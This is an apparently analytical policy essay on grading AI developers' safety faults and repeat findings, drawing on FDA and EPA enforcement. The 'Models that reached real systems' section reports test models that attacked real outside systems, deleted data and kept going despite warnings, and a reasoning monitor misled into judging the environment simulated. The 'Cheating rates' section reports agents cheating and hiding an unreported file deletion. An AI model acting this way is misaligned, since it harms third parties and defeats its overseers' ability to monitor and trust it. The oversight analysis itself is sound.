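Officials would grade each fault as if it would go uncorrected, so that a company's promises to fix it don't affect the grade. They would grade a broken safeguard or a missing record by the danger it was supposed to control, unless they could confirm that other protections had held. They would call a route to harm credible only if experts could explain who might use the fault and what it would give them that they could not easily get elsewhere. Without that last condition, officials could call almost any jailbreak critical.

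The table applies the scale to five findings.

| Finding | Severity | Confidence | Conduct, for the sanction only |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's late safety framework | Minor, if the safeguards exist | High | Missed its own deadline |
| Anthropic's understated research acceleration | Serious | Medium | Public account firmer than the private one |
| Anthropic's tests connected to the real internet | Critical | High | Partner's test environment misconfigured; Anthropic disclosed the incidents |
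| Behaviour of the models in those tests | Serious | Medium | Anthropic had seen milder forms before |
| Gray Swan's cheating rates | No grade from the rate alone | High for the tests, lower for everyday use | No breach shown |

### A late document

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a draft safety framework in February 2025 and planned to revise it within three months. It missed that date and published the revision in August. No law then required a framework, but since January 2026 a large developer that failed to publish one would be violating California's SB 53. The delay alone harms nobody, so the fault is minor if the company was already running the safeguards that the document should have described. If it was not, the late document is only the visible part of a much worse fault. A regulator should therefore ask for proof that the safeguards work before it settles the grade.

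Anthropic's omission of the contractor platforms from its February risk report would have looked to an auditor like a paperwork fault, but it concealed the failure of the filters against biological weapons. On this scale the filter gap was critical when Anthropic discovered it, because so many people had had unfiltered access and there were no logs to reveal misuse. A later review of transcripts lowered the estimated chance that anyone had misused the models, but this new evidence about the past did not make it safe to leave the filters off. The disclosure was also easy to overlook. The Next Web observed that most press coverage of the August report led with the misalignment rating, although the gap was the most serious thing in it.

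### A finding about research speed

METR's November finding concerned how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the public risk report as putting the speed-up at "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said an overall speed-up above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

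The public wording was not false, and METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk. But the understatement matters because a company that regularly rounds such figures down may adopt stronger safeguards later than its own policy requires. That creates a remote route to grave harm, so the finding is serious. Someone who thinks that automated research could quickly produce uncontrollable systems would call it critical. The scale cannot settle that disagreement, because it depends on how credible the route to mass casualties is.

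Confidence is only medium. METR's team mostly thought that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as before, but would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. METR worked from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models itself. It also said that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Accelerating research may not itself break any rule. The airline scale could not grade such a finding because it begins with a non-compliance, but a scale based on harm could. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. A regulator could respond with closer monitoring or earlier reporting, which protect the public without punishing anyone.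 It should also set an expiry date for the grade, since a judgment about July's models is weak evidence about the models a company uses in December.

### Models that reached real systems

In September Anthropic reported a fourth incident in which a model got into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test, after disclosing three in July. The same partner built all the tests. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left them connected. One model spread malicious software to outside systems and entered a security company's database. Another downloaded a real company's user data in bulk and deleted records. A third broke into outside accounts and stopped when it realised they were real. The fourth broke into other organisations' systems when it could not abandon its task.

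The test set-up was a critical fault. Anthropic was running models without their usual cyber safeguards and instructing them to attack, so an uncorrected connection to the internet would probably have led to more real victims, and stolen data can't be taken back. The harm was limited partly by luck. The third model's test happened to end well, but when Anthropic re-ran the model from various points in that test, it kept attacking in most of the re-runs. A regulator that graded the incident by its outcome would therefore have understated its severity.

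The models' behaviour is a separate fault. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because it thought the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it had concluded that they had interpreted the evidence with a bias towards continuing. The later view implies a higher risk of recurrence, because isolating the tests would fix a loose connection, but a model that explains away warnings could do damage in any badly secured environment. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

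Several facts support grading the behaviour as serious. Anthropic thinks it is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack, and the company's new live monitors caught it reliably. But a separate monitor, which reviews models' reasoning afterwards, would have missed the worst incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the environment as simulated. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents, and its results could justify a different grade.

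The severity of a finding does not depend on who was at fault. TechSpot reported that Anthropic admitted a "failure of operational security". Anthropic noted that in the separate incident at AISI, the testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. A regulator might reasonably treat Anthropic, its partner and AISI differently when deciding sanctions, but a model that attacks strangers' systems puts those strangers in equal danger in all three cases.

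### Cheating rates

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security startup Gray Swan, reports how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan runs 20 models through 25 scenarios and averages the share of runs in which each model cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash most, at 62.8%. In one example, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

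No cheating rate between 0.8% and 62.8% separates minor faults from serious ones. The expected number of serious losses is the number of tasks multiplied by the cheating rate and by the share of cheats that cause serious harm. A model that cheats on 0.8% of 100 million tasks cheats 800,000 times, more than a model that cheats on 62.8% of one million tasks. The harm per cheat can vary even more. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July occurred in six of 141,006 test runs, about 0.004%, and were far more serious than deleting a colleague's file.

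A regulator could set a limit on an agent's cheating rate by working backwards from the harm it will tolerate. To take invented figures, suppose it will tolerate one serious loss a day from an agent that does a million tasks a day, and that one cheat in a thousand causes such a loss. The cheating rate must then stay at or below 0.1%, which even GPT-6.2 Astra would exceed if it cheated as often in everyday use as in Gray Swan's tests. Officials who use this method have to state how much harm they will accept. The limit would be far higher for an agent that can only draft text than for one that can delete files or move money.

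The rate also depends on the test. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the passes under ordinary instructions, whereas an earlier audit by NIST, the US standards agency, found it in 0.3% of logs from one such benchmark. The strictest instructions cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran experiments with about 20,000 agents and found that they rarely cheated alone, but 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. UK AISI treats its measured rates as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cheating. A legal limit would therefore have to specify the test, the instructions and the method of detection.

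Cheating on harmless tasks may be a warning. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to worse behaviour. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, makes the same connection. A high rate of such cheating is a good reason to test a model on higher-stakes tasks, and the grade should depend on the results.

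### Grading before knowing the firm

Officials should grade a fault before they know whose it is. Otherwise they may be lenient with a company that has been helpful, or harsh with one that is in a public quarrel with the government, as Anthropic was in June. A company's name can also be a poor guide to how its models behave. In Gray Swan's tests, three of Google's models cheated in 8.0%, 18.6% and 62.8% of runs. One official could prepare a summary without the company's name, record or reply, and a second could grade the fault. Gray Swan uses a similar method in its public competitions, where people attack models without knowing which ones they are.

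The severity of a finding depends on its context. The same jailbreak is more dangerous in a product with hundreds of millions of users than in a research prototype, and more dangerous still if the developer has published the model's weights. Officials can put those facts in the summary without naming the company. They should include the number of users, what the model can do without permission, and which other safeguards are running, because all of these affect the potential harm or its likelihood.

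Hiding the company's name from the grader will often fail, because there are so few leading developers that a grader could identify most of them from the number of users alone. Recording the grade before the company replies still helps, because anyone can later see whether the reply changed the grade and whether it contained new evidence or only an apology.

A company's record is harder to ignore when grading severity, because a firm whose controls have failed before is probably more likely to have other faults. That justifies more frequent inspections and perhaps a heavier sanction, but a bad record does not make a gap in a filter more dangerous than the same gap at a company with a clean record.

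## Repeat findings and repeat offenders

The FDA can skip the warning letter when a firm repeats a similar violation, and New York will allow larger fines for later violations. Rules like these work only if officials can tell when two violations are the same. Depending on how a repeat is defined, a developer with four findings may have three repeats or none.

### When two findings are the same

A repeat finding has the same root cause as an earlier finding at the same company. The root cause is the failure that produced the fault, such as a launch process in which nobody checks the safety settings. A finding counts as a repeat only if it comes after the company has learned of the earlier one and before it has shown that it removed the cause.

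Regulators could also match findings by the clause the company broke instead of the cause, look at a single site instead of the whole company, or ignore findings older than a certain age. The hypothetical developer below has four findings in under three years.

| Finding | Date | Model and product | Requirement | Root cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January, year 1 | Model A, chat service | Run misuse filters | Nobody checked the settings before launch |
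| 2 | September, year 1 | Model B, chat service | Run misuse filters | Staff had tested the filter only in English |
| 3 | March, year 2 | Model C, coding service | Keep safety logs | Nobody checked the settings before launch |
| 4 | October, year 3 | Model D, coding service | Run misuse filters | Nobody checked the settings before launch |

The number of repeats depends on the rule for matching them.

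| What two findings must share | Repeats | Which findings |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 0 | None |
| The requirement and the product | 1 | 2 |
| The root cause and the product | 1 | 4 |
| The requirement, anywhere in the company | 2 | 2 and 4 |
| The root cause, anywhere in the company | 2 | 3 and 4 |
| The root cause, anywhere in the company, within 12 months | 0 | None |
| Either the requirement or the root cause, anywhere in the company | 3 | 2, 3 and 4 |

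Matching findings by requirement or by root cause gives two repeats across the company either way, but not the same two. Finding 2 was a violation of the same rule as finding 1, caused by a new mistake. In finding 3, the old mistake, which the company should have fixed by then, led to a violation of a different rule. Root cause is therefore the better test of whether a company learns from its mistakes.

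Matching findings by cause is also harder than matching them by clause number, because officials can read a clause number off a page but have to investigate a cause. The company has a reason to describe the cause narrowly, since almost no later fault will count as a repeat of "an engineer mistyped one setting". A description as broad as "poor quality management" would make almost every fault a repeat. A workable test is whether the correction the company promised after the earlier finding would have prevented the later one if carried out.

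The number of repeat offenders depends on how finely an agency sorts violations. *An FDA Analysis of Inspected Entities After Receiving Official Action Indicated Letters* (Jung, Swann and colleagues, 2021) followed up doctors whose conduct of drug trials had received the agency's worst grade. Eleven of those who continued running trials still had some violations at the next inspection. Nine of the eleven had repeated a broad type of violation, such as departing from the trial's plan. In two of the nine, the specific fault was different, as when a doctor first enrols ineligible patients and later skips required assessments. The FDA would therefore count nine repeat offenders by broad type of violation, but seven by specific fault.

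Counting repeat findings by site can hide a pattern across a company. The non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that since 2019 FDA inspectors had found major deficiencies at three of the four other factories that the generic drug maker Glenmark had used to supply Americans. Each factory's own file would show only part of this pattern. The FDA seems to have seen a company-wide problem too, since it told Glenmark, in a letter ProPublica quoted, to assess its manufacturing operations worldwide.

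Repeat findings at AI developers can't be counted by factory, and the nearest equivalents are models and products. Developers replace their models so often that matching findings by model shows no repeats for the invented developer, even though it never fixed its launch process.

Requiring that the company already knew of the earlier finding prevents the opposite mistake of counting incidents as repeats when they happened before the company knew of the problem. Four Anthropic models got into outside systems through tests that the same partner had built. If all those tests ran before anyone noticed the open connection, the result was four incidents with one cause. If another model escaped the same way after Anthropic had promised to isolate its tests, that would be a repeat.

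A fixed time limit can miss repeat faults at companies that the regulator seldom visits. If the limit is 12 months and inspectors come every two years, they will never record a repeat. A better rule closes the record after the company has passed inspections that looked specifically for the old fault. The history of one Indian drug factory, described below, suggests that one such inspection is not enough.

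### Why a record should matter

The basic economic model of punishment does not need a record of past offences. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from using their time and resources elsewhere. A firm deciding whether to obey a rule therefore compares the cost of complying with the expected penalty, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the fine. If inspectors visit 20% of firms and the fine is 200, the expected penalty is 40, and a firm that must spend 100 to comply will not. The regulator can raise the expected penalty to 100 by inspecting half of all firms or by increasing the fine to 500.

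In practice, both options are limited because inspectors cost money and laws cap fines, as California does at $1 million per violation. A record lets a regulator deter more violations with the same fines and inspectors.

In the two-period model in *On Offense History and the Theory of Deterrence* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998), a higher penalty for repeat offenders also deters the first offence, because an offender who is caught once will face the higher penalty if caught again. Suppose the chance of detection is 20% and the fine is 200 for a first offence and 400 for a second. If a firm expects to offend in both periods and inspectors catch it in the first, it pays 200 and its expected fine in the second period rises from 40 to 80. Detection therefore costs it 240 instead of 200, and the expected penalty for the first offence is 48 instead of 40. The increase is small because the firm pays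 the higher fine only if it offends again and inspectors catch it again.

A company's record also helps a regulator judge why a fault occurred. A single fault can reasonably be explained as an honest mistake. If the same cause produces another fault after the company has promised to remove it, the company either did not try hard enough or does not know how. These two cases call for different responses, because a larger fine may change a careless company's priorities but will not teach an incompetent company how to fix the problem.

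### Harrington's two inspection groups

The economist Winston Harrington showed in 1988 that a record can have a much larger effect if it also determines how often inspectors come. Cason and Gangadharan (2006) described and tested his model in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*. In the model, the regulator inspects firms in group 1 rarely and treats them mildly, while firms in group 2 face frequent inspections and larger fines. A group 1 firm moves to group 2 if inspectors find a violation, and it can return to group 1 if they later find it complying.

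Suppose complying costs a firm 100 per period, the fine is 200, and a cost one period later counts for 0.95 as much as a cost now. In group 1, the regulator inspects 10% of firms each period and imposes no fines. In group 2, it inspects 40%, fines violators, and moves half of the firms it finds in compliance back to group 1. A complying firm in group 2 therefore has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 chance of leaving each period. A firm that considered only the current period would never comply, because its expected fine is zero in group 1 and 0.4 × 200 = 80 in group 2, both less than the 100 that complying costs.

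Now consider a firm that breaks the rule in group 1 and complies in group 2. Let V₁ and V₂ be its total expected future costs when it starts in each group:

V₁ = 0.95 × (0.9 V₁ + 0.1 V₂)

V₂ = 100 + 0.95 × (0.8 V₂ + 0.2 V₁)

The solution is about 567 for V₁ and 866 for V₂. If the firm broke the rule for one period in group 2, it would expect to pay 80 now and would stay there, for a total cost of 80 + 0.95 × 866, or about 902. Complying is cheaper overall. It costs 20 more than the expected fine, but it gives the firm a one-in-five chance of returning to group 1, which is worth about 57. In group 1, complying for one period would raise the firm's total cost from 567 to about 639, so it breaks the rule there.

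Each period, 10% of the firms in group 1 move to group 2, and 20% of those in group 2 move back. These flows balance when group 1 is twice as large as group 2, so a firm spends a third of its time in group 2 and complies only then. The average inspection rate is ⅔ × 10% + ⅓ × 40% = 20%. If the regulator spread the same inspections evenly, the expected fine would be 40 and no firm would comply. The regulator in this example never collects a fine, because firms break the rule only in group 1, which has no fines.

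Spreading inspections evenly is a weak baseline, however. A regulator could instead permanently pick a third of firms and inspect them slightly more than half the time. Those firms would always comply, and the average inspection rate would be only about 17%. Harrington's scheme can bring the average down to 14%, with firms still complying a third of the time, if the regulator uses an inspection rate of 22% in group 2 and releases 91% of the firms it finds complying. But these firms would be almost indifferent between complying and not, and Cason and Gangadharan noted that people in experiments need a clearer incentive. Permanent selection would also treat identical firms differently and let the other firms know they won't be inspected.

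The release rate matters as much as the fine. The results below use the original example and change only the share of complying firms that the regulator releases after an inspection.

| Share released after a clean inspection | Share of time the firm complies | Average inspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 16% |
| 50% | 33% | 20% |
| 25% | 50% | 25% |
| 5% | 0% | 40% |

Releasing firms more slowly increases compliance but requires more inspections, until release becomes so unlikely that firms give up. In this example, that happens when the regulator releases fewer than about one in ten of the complying firms it inspects. A permanent blacklist also leads firms to give up. Cason and Gangadharan cite a three-group scheme in which habitual offenders can never leave the worst group. It greatly reduces violations if inspections are always accurate, but if they sometimes condemn an innocent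 firm, every firm eventually ends up in the worst group. Counting every new jailbreak as a repeat finding would have the same effect, since no developer may be able to prevent them all. A regulator should count a jailbreak as a repeat only if it uses a bypass that the developer had already said it had closed.

Developers also lose the incentive to comply if they can leave group 2 by accident. Suppose each period lasts three months, the developer replaces its leading model about every six months, and the regulator files findings under the model. The developer then has an even chance each period of losing its record, whether or not it complies. The expected gain from complying in group 2 falls from 57 to about 14, which is less than the extra cost of 20, so the developer breaks the rule in both groups. If the regulator files findings under the company instead, replacing the model doesn't affect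 the incentive.

The scheme is poorly suited to dangerous faults, because the firm in the example breaks the rule two-thirds of the time. To change that, the regulator would have to raise the expected fine in group 1 above the cost of complying. Harrington's method therefore suits faults whose harm the public can tolerate for a while, such as late reports or incomplete records. A critical finding, such as a missing filter against biological weapons, needs immediate correction, whatever the company's group.

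### How people and firms respond to a record

Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 Purdue University students, who each made 61 choices between complying and violating for small cash payments. The chance of inspection was 20% in group 1 and 50% in group 2, with fines of 50 and 300. In the condition closest to the worked example, complying cost 200 and the expected fine in group 2 was 150, but the chance of release after a clean inspection was 90%. The theory predicts that everyone will comply in group 2 and nobody in group 1. The students complied 63% of the time in group 2 and 11% in group 1. Overall, violations rose when complying cost more and when release was less likely, but more gradually than the theory predicts, because the students did not calculate exactly. Companies can calculate better, but their managers leave and their budgets run out.

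Cason and Gangadharan cite field studies with similar results. American regulators inspected paper mills more often for one or two quarters after finding a violation. At Canadian petroleum storage sites, inspections deterred later violations only slightly.

*Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) proposed moving firms into the target group at random and letting them out only after an inspection finds them complying. This needs fewer inspections than Harrington's scheme, but it would be hard to defend to a developer that had done nothing wrong. In an earlier tax experiment, auditors who found cheating then examined previous years, which produced better compliance than checking future years. Cason and Gangadharan thought this impractical for pollution, because nobody can go back and measure last year's emissions. AI is more like tax, since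 a developer that keeps its logs can reproduce last year's settings and many of last year's conversations. A regulator could automatically review past logs after a finding, provided that the law requires developers to keep them.

*Regulatory Dealing* suggests another explanation, besides Harrington's, of why firms obey regulators who seldom punish them. In its account, an agency may tolerate violations in some places to win more compliance in others. If AI regulators make such bargains, a fault may stay open for a year because the regulator agreed to tolerate it if the firm fixed something worse. Regulators would need to record these bargains so that later officials don't mistake an open fault for defiance.

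### Repeat offenders under the Clean Air Act

The best estimate of what escalation adds in practice comes from *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020), a study of how the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) enforces the Clean Air Act. The EPA classifies each industrial plant as compliant, a regular violator or a "high priority violator". It uses the last label for especially bad or repeated violations, and a plant loses it only after resolving every outstanding violation.

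In a 2018 working paper, revised in 2019, Blundell and colleagues report how the EPA's treatment of plants changed with the plants' status. Their data covered 107,705 plants in seven polluting industries from 2007 to 2013.

| Per quarter | Compliant | Regular violator | High priority violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an inspection | 8.5% | 23.4% | 39.6% |
| Average fine | $40 | $610 | $8,050 |
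| Chance of a new violation | 0.3% | 3.2% | 9.3% |
| Chance that the plant invests in pollution control | Not counted | 4.9% | 17.5% |

The inspection rates for compliant plants and high priority violators are close to the 10% and 40% in the worked example. One Texas oil refinery became a high priority violator in 2011, after a closed valve caused a leak of benzene and other chemicals. Because of that status, a small release in 2012, similar to earlier ones, brought double the usual fine. The refinery returned to normal treatment in 2013, after two investments in pollution control.

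Blundell and colleagues could not remove escalation experimentally, so they modeled each plant's decision to invest. In the model, a plant invests when doing so costs less than the inspections, fines and violator status it expects otherwise. They estimated how much each of these cost the plants from the plants' actual choices and from differences in enforcement between regions and industries. Being a high priority violator cost the average plant the equivalent of a $10,900 fine every quarter, on top of the actual fines. A new investment was equivalent to a fine of $480,000.

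They then simulated other rules. If the EPA had fined every violator at the same rate while collecting the same total, pollution damage would have been 164% higher. To keep damage at its actual level without escalation, it would have had to collect 519% more in fines. In the working paper's simulations, the flat rule would also have left nearly 23 times as many plants in high priority status. Making fines rise even more steeply would have changed little, so the main gain comes from having escalation at all.

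These results depend on the assumption that plants look ahead and minimise their costs. The data also cover only large investments, not small operating improvements. Still, the estimate uses more than two million quarterly observations, far more than any AI regulator is likely to have. It also uses the damage from each plant's emissions as a measure of harm. AI oversight has no comparable measure, so a regulator that copied the EPA's three levels could not easily check whether they worked.

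### What the FDA's records contain

KFF Health News' *When Medicine Makes Patients Sicker* found 70 drug plants, most of them in the United States, that FDA inspectors had cited at least four times for the same violation in the decade to October 2018. More than a third of the 70 had recalled a product at some point. Inspectors cited Altaire Pharmaceuticals in New York five times for inadequate procedures for sterile drugs and told it to correct each of 15 violations at least twice. These counts include only repeat citations of the same plant under the same clause, so they leave out plants that repeated a mistake but were cited under different rules.

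Supplement makers improved after a bad inspection, but problems remained. Natural Products Insider's *FDA Targets High-Risk Firms for Dietary Supplement GMP Reinspections* reports on 63 firms that the FDA reinspected in fiscal 2015, 32 of which had earlier been graded OAI, the agency's worst grade. Among those 32, the average number of observations fell from eight to five, and the share that failed to test the identity of an ingredient fell from 44% to 22%. Part of that improvement may be chance, since firms selected for a very bad inspection tend to do better at the next one anyway. Cara Welch, an FDA official, said that basic failures such as missing tests were still the most common, and thought the agency was moving away from giving a firm three or four inspections before shutting it down.

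There is less evidence on medical device makers. FDA Law Blog's *Medical Device Enforcement and Quality Report* describes an FDA report in which firms had tended to correct their violations by the follow-up inspection. But an FDA official quoted in RAPS's *FDA compliance chiefs detail FY2023 trends, plans* said the device centre was developing strategies for companies that go "in and out of compliance" within a short period. The firm in Harrington's model behaves the same way, complying under close inspection and lapsing once it ends.

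The most encouraging figures are for doctors who run clinical trials, not for factories. Of the 90 doctors whom Jung and colleagues could follow after an OAI letter, 63 had stopped running trials of drugs that the FDA's drug centre oversees. The other 27 had a follow-up inspection. None received a second OAI grade, and 16 had no objectionable conditions. We should not expect the same from AI developers, because a doctor can give up trials and go on treating patients, while a developer cannot give up building models without closing its business. The doctors who stayed may also have been the ones most willing to improve, and eight of those who left did so because the FDA disqualified them.

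Regulators inspect troubled firms more often, which is a problem for all these counts. According to Pharma Manufacturing, tentative results from more than 38,000 FDA inspections between 1990 and 2003 showed that plants with an OAI grade were 13% more likely to face another inspection. More visits produce more repeat findings even if the plant is no worse. Suppose inspectors have a 30% chance of finding a certain fault on each visit to either of two plants. If they visit one plant twice in ten years, they have a 9% chance of finding the fault at least twice. If they visit the other eight times, the chance is 74%. Follow-up visits add to the effect because inspectors go straight to the old fault.

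There is also an opposite bias, because a plant that nobody inspects may repeat an old fault without receiving a finding. RAPS reported a study of foreign inspections between 2012 and 2022 in which plants complied less as more time passed since their last inspection. Extra scrutiny is unlikely to explain the whole difference between good and bad records. In the Clean Air Act data, the EPA inspected high priority violators almost five times as often as compliant plants but found new violations about 29 times as often. The violators' emissions were also higher. Pollution from the average power plant or other utility did about $15 million of damage per quarter while the plant was compliant, and $78 million while it was a high priority violator.

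A fairer measure divides the number of repeats by the number of inspections that looked for the old fault. This is easier to calculate for device makers, because FDA's *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026) gives follow-up inspections their own reporting code. The FDA's public database is less suitable. According to the notes on FDA's *Inspections* page, the citations omit lists that investigators wrote by hand, and inspections awaiting a final enforcement action do not appear. One inspection can also produce several grades, so a careless count could include the same bad inspection twice. An AI regulator should also inspect a few companies at random, because only inspections that ignore companies' records can show whether those with bad records really are worse.

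### Eight years at Halol

The FDA took eight years to ban a Sun Pharma factory in Halol, India, from the American market. Sun Pharma is one of the largest exporters of drugs to the United States. ProPublica reconstructed the factory's history from inspection reports and company letters, some of which it sued the FDA to obtain.

Three inspectors visited in September 2014 and found that the factory had no procedures to prevent contamination of its injectable drugs and had not determined whether unknown impurities were toxic. Water dripped from the ceiling into buckets in a sterile manufacturing area. A month later Sun told the FDA that it had hired consultants and would send regular updates. By February 2015 it was reporting more than 120 fixes. The agency still sent a warning letter in December 2015, 15 months after the inspection. In it, the agency declared the factory's drugs "adulterated"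 and told executives to improve their oversight of quality.

Sun's managers went to FDA headquarters in January 2016 to describe their progress, and the company pledged $218 million for improvements. Inspectors found more problems that year. Some tablets for Parkinson's disease were not dissolving properly, and Sun recalled 8,500 bottles. The company sent more letters in 2017. Inspectors found further faults in February and August 2018.

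In December 2018 the factory appeared to have recovered. Inspectors who visited because Sun wanted to sell three new injectable drugs in the United States recorded that it had corrected the earlier problems. One month later Sun recalled 135,000 vials of a muscle relaxant used in surgery because of glass particles that could cause life-threatening blood clots. Inspections in June and December 2019 found more faults in the production of injectables. Inspectors also learned that year that employees could edit the results of microbiological tests without oversight. After the December 2019 inspection, the agency held an urgent call with Sun. The company then temporarily stopped its sterile production line, and early in 2020 it sent the FDA a plan for resuming shipments.

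Inspectors next reported serious faults in 2022. Sun had received 811 complaints about crystals in vials of one injectable drug since January 2020, and it could not show that the people who tested the vials were properly trained. In December 2022 the FDA banned the factory's products from the United States, though it exempted more than a dozen drugs. Inspectors returned in June 2025 for the first time since the ban. ProPublica reported that they found the factory had not investigated bacteria in test vials or dealt with damaged equipment that had shed metal into drugs. Liquid was again dripping through the ceiling. The FDA kept the ban in place.

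Matching these findings by clause would make the factory's record look better than it was. Tablets that do not dissolve, glass in vials and editable test results break different rules, so some would count as first offences. But in its 2015 warning letter, the FDA had already blamed weak oversight by management, a likely common cause. If so, the 2016 findings were repeats, and the FDA had a reason to escalate six years before it did.

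The December 2018 inspection is the best argument against closing a record after one good result. Sun knew what the inspectors had criticised, and it needed a good result to get new products approved. If a regulator had closed the record then, the 2019 faults would have looked like the start of a new case. A stricter rule would require at least two clean inspections, one of them unannounced and held when no approval depended on it.

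Harrington's model fits part of this history, since the factory improved when it had something to gain and then lapsed. But the model assumes that a firm can comply whenever it chooses to pay, and Sun may not have known how. A senior FDA employee told ProPublica that the company might be hiding problems or might have "no clue" how to make drugs properly. The June 2025 findings make lack of knowledge a more plausible explanation, because Sun had been losing sales because of the ban for two and a half years and still had not fixed the ceiling.

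## Time to correction

Time to correction runs from a finding until the regulator has verified the fix. At Sun Pharma's Halol plant it lasted years, partly because the FDA took 15 months to send its warning letter. The total includes both the firm's repair time and the time the regulator takes to write to the firm and check its work, and neither side controls the other's share. A regulator that measures only the total cannot tell whether to press the firm harder or hire more inspectors.

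### Who controls the delay

The total divides into five intervals, three of which the regulator controls.

| Interval | Who controls it | The FDA's target |
|---|---|---|
| Finding to formal notice | Regulator | 30 working days in general, about six months for drug factories |
| Notice to the firm's plan | Firm | 15 working days |
| Plan to fix | Firm | The date the firm proposes |
| Fix to verification | Regulator | "Promptly" after that date |
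| Verification to closure | Regulator | 65 working days |

A drug factory's managers learn of a finding when the investigator leaves the Form 483, but any warning letter comes later. The FDA's manual gives staff 15 working days to recommend a letter and reviewers another 15 to accept or reject the recommendation, but a separate agreement overrides that timetable for drug factories. According to Lachman Consultants' *Transparency for Decision Making Process Coming to an Inspection Near You* (2018), the agency allows itself 90 days for grading and another three months to act on a bad grade.

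A sensible firm responds before the letter arrives. Covington's *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance on Responding to FDA Form 483 Observations* (2026) summarises the agency's advice on the firm's voluntary reply to the Form 483, due within 15 business days. If a fault is too complex to fix by then, the firm should send a plan and timetable and describe its interim measures. The FDA also wants the reply signed by an executive who allocates resources and can carry out the promises. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Responding to Form 483 Observations*, the agency may ignore a late reply when it grades the inspection.

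The deadline for answering a warning letter is set by custom, not law. Walsh, Kim and Petrikovsky (2025), in *You've Got Mail, and Twice the Time to Respond!*, reviewed about 200 letters to device makers from the previous five years and found only two that allowed 30 business days instead of 15. The letter asks the firm when it will finish each correction and why any will be delayed. The firm therefore chooses the correction dates. It knows best how long the work will take, but it also has a reason to propose later dates than it needs.

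According to the FDA's *About Warning and Close-Out Letters*, the agency closes a case only after the firm has made its corrections and the FDA has verified them, usually by inspecting again. Under the FDA's manual, staff should verify corrections promptly, but there is no deadline, and the wait depends on how many investigators are free. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 1,065 drug inspections in fiscal 2023, 36% fewer than in fiscal 2019, a drop the FDA attributed partly to reduced investigator capacity. Once officials have the information they need, they should issue the close-out letter, the formal notice that the firm has corrected its violations, within 65 working days.

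The legal deadlines for reporting AI incidents limit none of these intervals.

### What the FDA's figures show

Every year the FDA must publish how long enforcement takes at factories named in pending applications for drug approval. Its report for fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024, gives these medians for factories with the worst inspection grade.

| Response | Days from Form 483 to response | Days from response to resolution |
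|---|---|---|
| Warning letter | 183 | 1,722 |
| Import alert | 159 | 1,455 |
| Regulatory meeting | 168 | 967 |

The middle column covers 27 responses and the last column covers 23 resolutions, so at least one median in each comes from fewer than ten cases. The two columns describe different sets of cases, so adding them would not give a typical total time. A case counts as resolved when the factory has fixed its faults, the FDA has confirmed this, and the agency has closed the letter or lifted the alert.

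The 183 days from Form 483 to warning letter are almost exactly the six months the agency allows itself. The 1,722 days from letter to close-out are more than four and a half years. A letter closed out in fiscal 2024 after that long was sent in 2019 or the first days of 2020, so the typical case in this group spanned the pandemic. The American Pharmacists Association's *FDA inspections declined since pandemic, new study finds* notes that the FDA inspected no factories in China or India between April 2020 and March 2021. Part of the 1,722 days was probably spent waiting for an inspector. The FDA does not publish how much, which is a good reason for a new regulator to record the intervals separately.

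The figures also leave out slow cases. The time to a letter covers only inspections from the same fiscal year, so it could not include a letter as late as the one to Halol. The time to resolution covers only firms that reached it, and the FDA acknowledges that some firms choose not to fix their faults or never fix them adequately.

There is almost no data on correction times for medical devices. The same report covers only factories tied to applications for the highest-risk devices, and it records one response, 95 days after the Form 483, and no resolutions. It lists the median time to resolution as 0 days because there were no resolved cases to measure.

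In *Inside Warning Letters*, Li and Gibbs examined a much larger set of 3,678 letters that the FDA issued between January 2020 and September 2025. On average, the agency sent a letter 124 days after the inspection or other review ended. The manual allows 30 working days, or about six weeks, so they concluded that practice did not match the written procedure. This criticism is fair for most products, but the manual exempts drug factories from that timetable.

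Their average is shorter than the FDA's median because the letters are so different. The FDA's tobacco centre sent 1,237 of them, and others followed a website review, which takes much less work than a factory inspection. The agency once reviewed a cosmetics company's site and sent the letter the same day. Better organisation may also shorten such delays. In *Trends In FDA FY 2025 Warning Letters* (Hartmann and Oestreich, 2026), the head of compliance at the FDA's biologics centre reports that letters have taken a third of the time since a reorganisation in October 2024. This is weak evidence for the whole agency because it is an official's remark about a centre whose products drew only 13 inspection-based letters that year.

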